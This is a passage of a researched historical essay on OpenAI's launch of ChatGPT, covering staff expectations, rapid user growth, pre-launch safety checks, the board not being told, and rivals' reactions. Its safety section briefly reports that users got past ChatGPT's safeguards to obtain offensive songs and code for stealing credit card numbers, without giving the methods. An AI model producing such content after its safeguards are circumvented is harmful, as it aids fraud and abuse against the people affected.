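The team's own trial had lukewarm results. They gave the prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Turley emailed every one of them daily to ask how it was going. Fedus recalled to The Verge that about 10% of them, or roughly five people, used it every day. Two testers, who may have been among those five, were startup founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took this as a sign of lasting appeal, and Fedus told Heaven in 2023 that the private trial had given them some confidence. With so few testers, all of whom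 knew somebody at OpenAI, the results could have meant either weak interest or lasting appeal.

The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten difficult questions. Mark Chen, who was OpenAI's chief research officer by 2025, recalled on the company's podcast that Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Staff then discussed whether to launch at all. Chen called this a "very famous story" at the company, so retelling may have embellished it. In his account, the doubt was about whether the world would respond to ChatGPT. Sutskever had reportedly burned an effigy of a deceptive AGI two months earlier, but Chen does not describe him as worried that this model was dangerous.

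Employees also guessed how many people would use it:

| Source | What staff guessed |
|---|---|
| Slack poll reported by The Verge | Mostly 10,000 to 50,000; somebody suggested a million and others called it wildly optimistic |
| Betting pool reported by The Atlantic | At most 100,000 in the first week |

The account of the betting pool comes from the magazine's November 2023 article, which Willison quotes. The two accounts may describe the same guesses. If so, the person who said a million either didn't bet or was left out of one account.

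By either account, nearly everyone's guess was far too low. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* quotes a tweet in which Altman wrote that GPT-3 had taken about 24 months to reach a million sign-ups. ChatGPT reached a million in five days, and after two months it had more than 30 million users, according to two people who told Roose they knew the figures. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours. Turley remembered thinking on the first day that the dashboard was broken, on the second that this might be a local craze among Japanese Reddit users, and on the third that it would die off. Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host and a former colleague, recalled that Altman was still telling staff at the Christmas party that interest would fade.

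In most respects, people inside OpenAI understood their technology better than anyone else. Some had been using GPT-4 since August. In early 2020, when most of the public had never heard of a language model, half the company expected AGI to arrive within 15 years. Their high opinion of the technology helps explain why they expected so little of ChatGPT, which they saw as an old model with a better interface. Roose reported that some employees, used to working with the latest systems every day, thought it might seem boring. Agarwal said of the models, "We forget how surprising they can be for the outside world."

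The staff rated what language models could do, and would soon do, far higher than the public did, and they were not far wrong. But they badly underestimated how much ordinary people would enjoy talking to one. Capability tests can't correct that mistake, because ChatGPT, which became a household name, scored about the same as predecessors that did not.

Opinion inside OpenAI varied. Nathan Labenz, the outside tester, had found some staff unsure that even GPT-4 was a breakthrough. The claim that everyone was surprised also helps OpenAI, because it makes it seem unlikely that the company meant to start a race. But Roose's sources described the surprise within two months of the launch, when they had less reason to care about that impression, and the modest label on launch day is consistent with their account.

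### The safety checks

OpenAI's team prepared for ChatGPT much as it had for earlier models. Agarwal told Heaven that the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already in use and seemed safe enough. Training on human preferences had also taught ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests. Testers still got some bad answers from it, but GPT-3.5 gave the same kinds of bad answers.

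Schulman said the team's biggest worry was that ChatGPT made things up, but that other models with the same problem were already public. If ChatGPT was more accurate and safer than those models, he said, "it should be good to go". Before the launch, the team confirmed that it seemed somewhat better, according to what he called "our limited evaluations".

OpenAI had judged the last version of GPT-2 in much the same way. Comparing a new model with its predecessor can understate the risk if the new model reaches many more people. If ChatGPT gave harmful answers half as often as its predecessor but had ten times as many users asking similar questions, it would still give five times as many harmful answers in total. The team had expected perhaps 50,000 users, and within two months ChatGPT had 600 times as many. By underestimating its popularity, the team therefore also underestimated the risk,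 although most bad answers were presumably harmless and the number of useful answers grew as well.

Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", that outside groups did the same, and that trusted users had early access. Kim told The Verge that nobody had yet tested the system's security vulnerabilities when the two-week sprint began, so the team concentrated on red-teaming. GPT-4, by comparison, got six months of safety work. If The Atlantic's account is right, Leike can't have meant "everybody" literally. In a passage Willison quotes, the magazine reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched.

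OpenAI also chose to restrict ChatGPT less than DALL-E 2, its image generator from earlier that year. DALL-E 2 had many safeguards, including blocked words. Some executives, including Altman, had found these safeguards heavy-handed, three people with knowledge of their views told Roose. ChatGPT could discuss politics, sex and religion more freely. OpenAI used a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content, and said in the launch post that it expected the filter to miss some.

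Users soon found ways around the safeguards. They got ChatGPT to write songs about God's love for rapist priests and code to steal credit card numbers. Agarwal and Leike said these tricks had not surprised them. That is believable, since OpenAI had warned on launch day that ChatGPT would sometimes respond to harmful instructions and had offered prizes of up to $500 in credit for useful reports of problems. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would care about the chatbot's politics.

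The objections that staff have described were mostly about quality, with people wanting a better model, a more finished product or both. The Atlantic mentions concerns about "readiness", which could include safety. When Leike resigned in 2024, he accused OpenAI of letting safety take "a backseat to shiny products", but in the 2023 oral history he had defended the way the company released ChatGPT. Some employees may have opposed the launch as dangerous and never said so publicly, but it is at least as likely that very few did, because they expected so few people to use it.

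### What the board knew

Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She said so in a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, according to the courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). The way she found out hadn't surprised her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". She took it as evidence that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Toner had told the same story on a podcast in 2024, so she did not come up with it for the trial.

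Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) extends this to the whole board in its headline. That can't be literally true, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all directors, and by Chen's account Sutskever was questioning the model the night before. The complaint is that directors who worked at OpenAI did not tell directors whose role was to supervise it. Altman, as chief executive, had the clearest duty to tell them, but Brockman and Sutskever could have too.

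Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, supported Toner. Robertson and colleagues noted that she testified to "extreme concern" among the "entire board", herself included, because nobody had communicated with the directors about "that whole massive thing". It was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) describes this as concern about releasing ChatGPT, but her words are about the lack of communication. The word "massive" also suggests that the directors complained after the release, since nobody knew on 30 November how big ChatGPT would be.

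Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she worked for Musk's company Neuralink and was the mother of four of his children. California Insider's *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers portrayed her as his ally inside the company and pointed to contradictions in her earlier deposition. She also presumably didn't mean to include Altman when she said the "entire board." But she agrees on the main fact with Toner, who had no such tie to Musk, and OpenAI's later directors didn't deny that fact when they had the chance.

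At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had misled people he did business with, and Altman replied, "I do not think so," according to DW. His reported answers were about his honesty in general and did not address whether he told the directors about ChatGPT or thought he needed to.

The fullest defence came from Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. They replied to Toner and her former colleague Tasha McCauley in The Economist in May 2024. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) called it a week of "dueling op-eds". *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a forum post by the blogger Zvi, quotes passages in which Taylor and Summers described ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful OpenAI's models were in conversation, and said it used a model that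 had been available for more than eight months. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

Taylor and Summers also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had not dismissed Altman over product safety or the pace of development. That finding does not address Toner's complaint that Altman kept directors uninformed, which he could have done even if the product was safe. Taylor and Summers were not on the old board, so they could not know from their own experience how he had treated it.

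Their description of ChatGPT is a better argument because it matches what staff believed at the time, and a board doesn't expect to hear about every new interface for an existing model. Zvi, usually a harsh critic of Altman, accepted much of this. He called the failure to tell the directors a serious lapse in process but "not that big a deal" on its own, and thought it mattered mainly as part of a longer pattern. The India test and the three GPT-4 features are the other parts of that pattern from the same months.

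The defence is weaker if Roose's sources were right about the fear of rivals. Top executives would not normally change their plans for GPT-4 to release a small research project ahead of competitors. The board's job was to hold the company to its Charter, which warned against such races. Even if nobody could have predicted 30 million users, the executives would have known why they were hurrying, and that was worth telling the directors, if only in a short email.

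### How rivals responded

Within two months, Google had declared a "code red" and was speeding up many of its AI products. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was preparing a similar chatbot for March. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. Microsoft had agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and planned to put OpenAI's technology into Bing. Roose listed all of these developments in his February column.

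Several of these companies already had chatbots when ChatGPT launched. Google had LaMDA, Anthropic had an early Claude, and Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot in India. They learned little from ChatGPT about how to build one, but they saw that the public would use a chatbot that still made things up, and waiting began to look commercially risky. OpenAI's executives had feared that another company would release a chatbot first, and their own release gave other companies a strong reason to hurry.

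Altman seems to have seen some danger in this. When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the post, saying it was unwise to advertise such rapid growth, according to two people who saw the exchange. Others familiar with his thinking told Roose that he worried about a backlash from regulators and inflated expectations for later models. He also publicly called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and warned people not to rely on it for anything important. By February, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT subscriptions for $20 a month.
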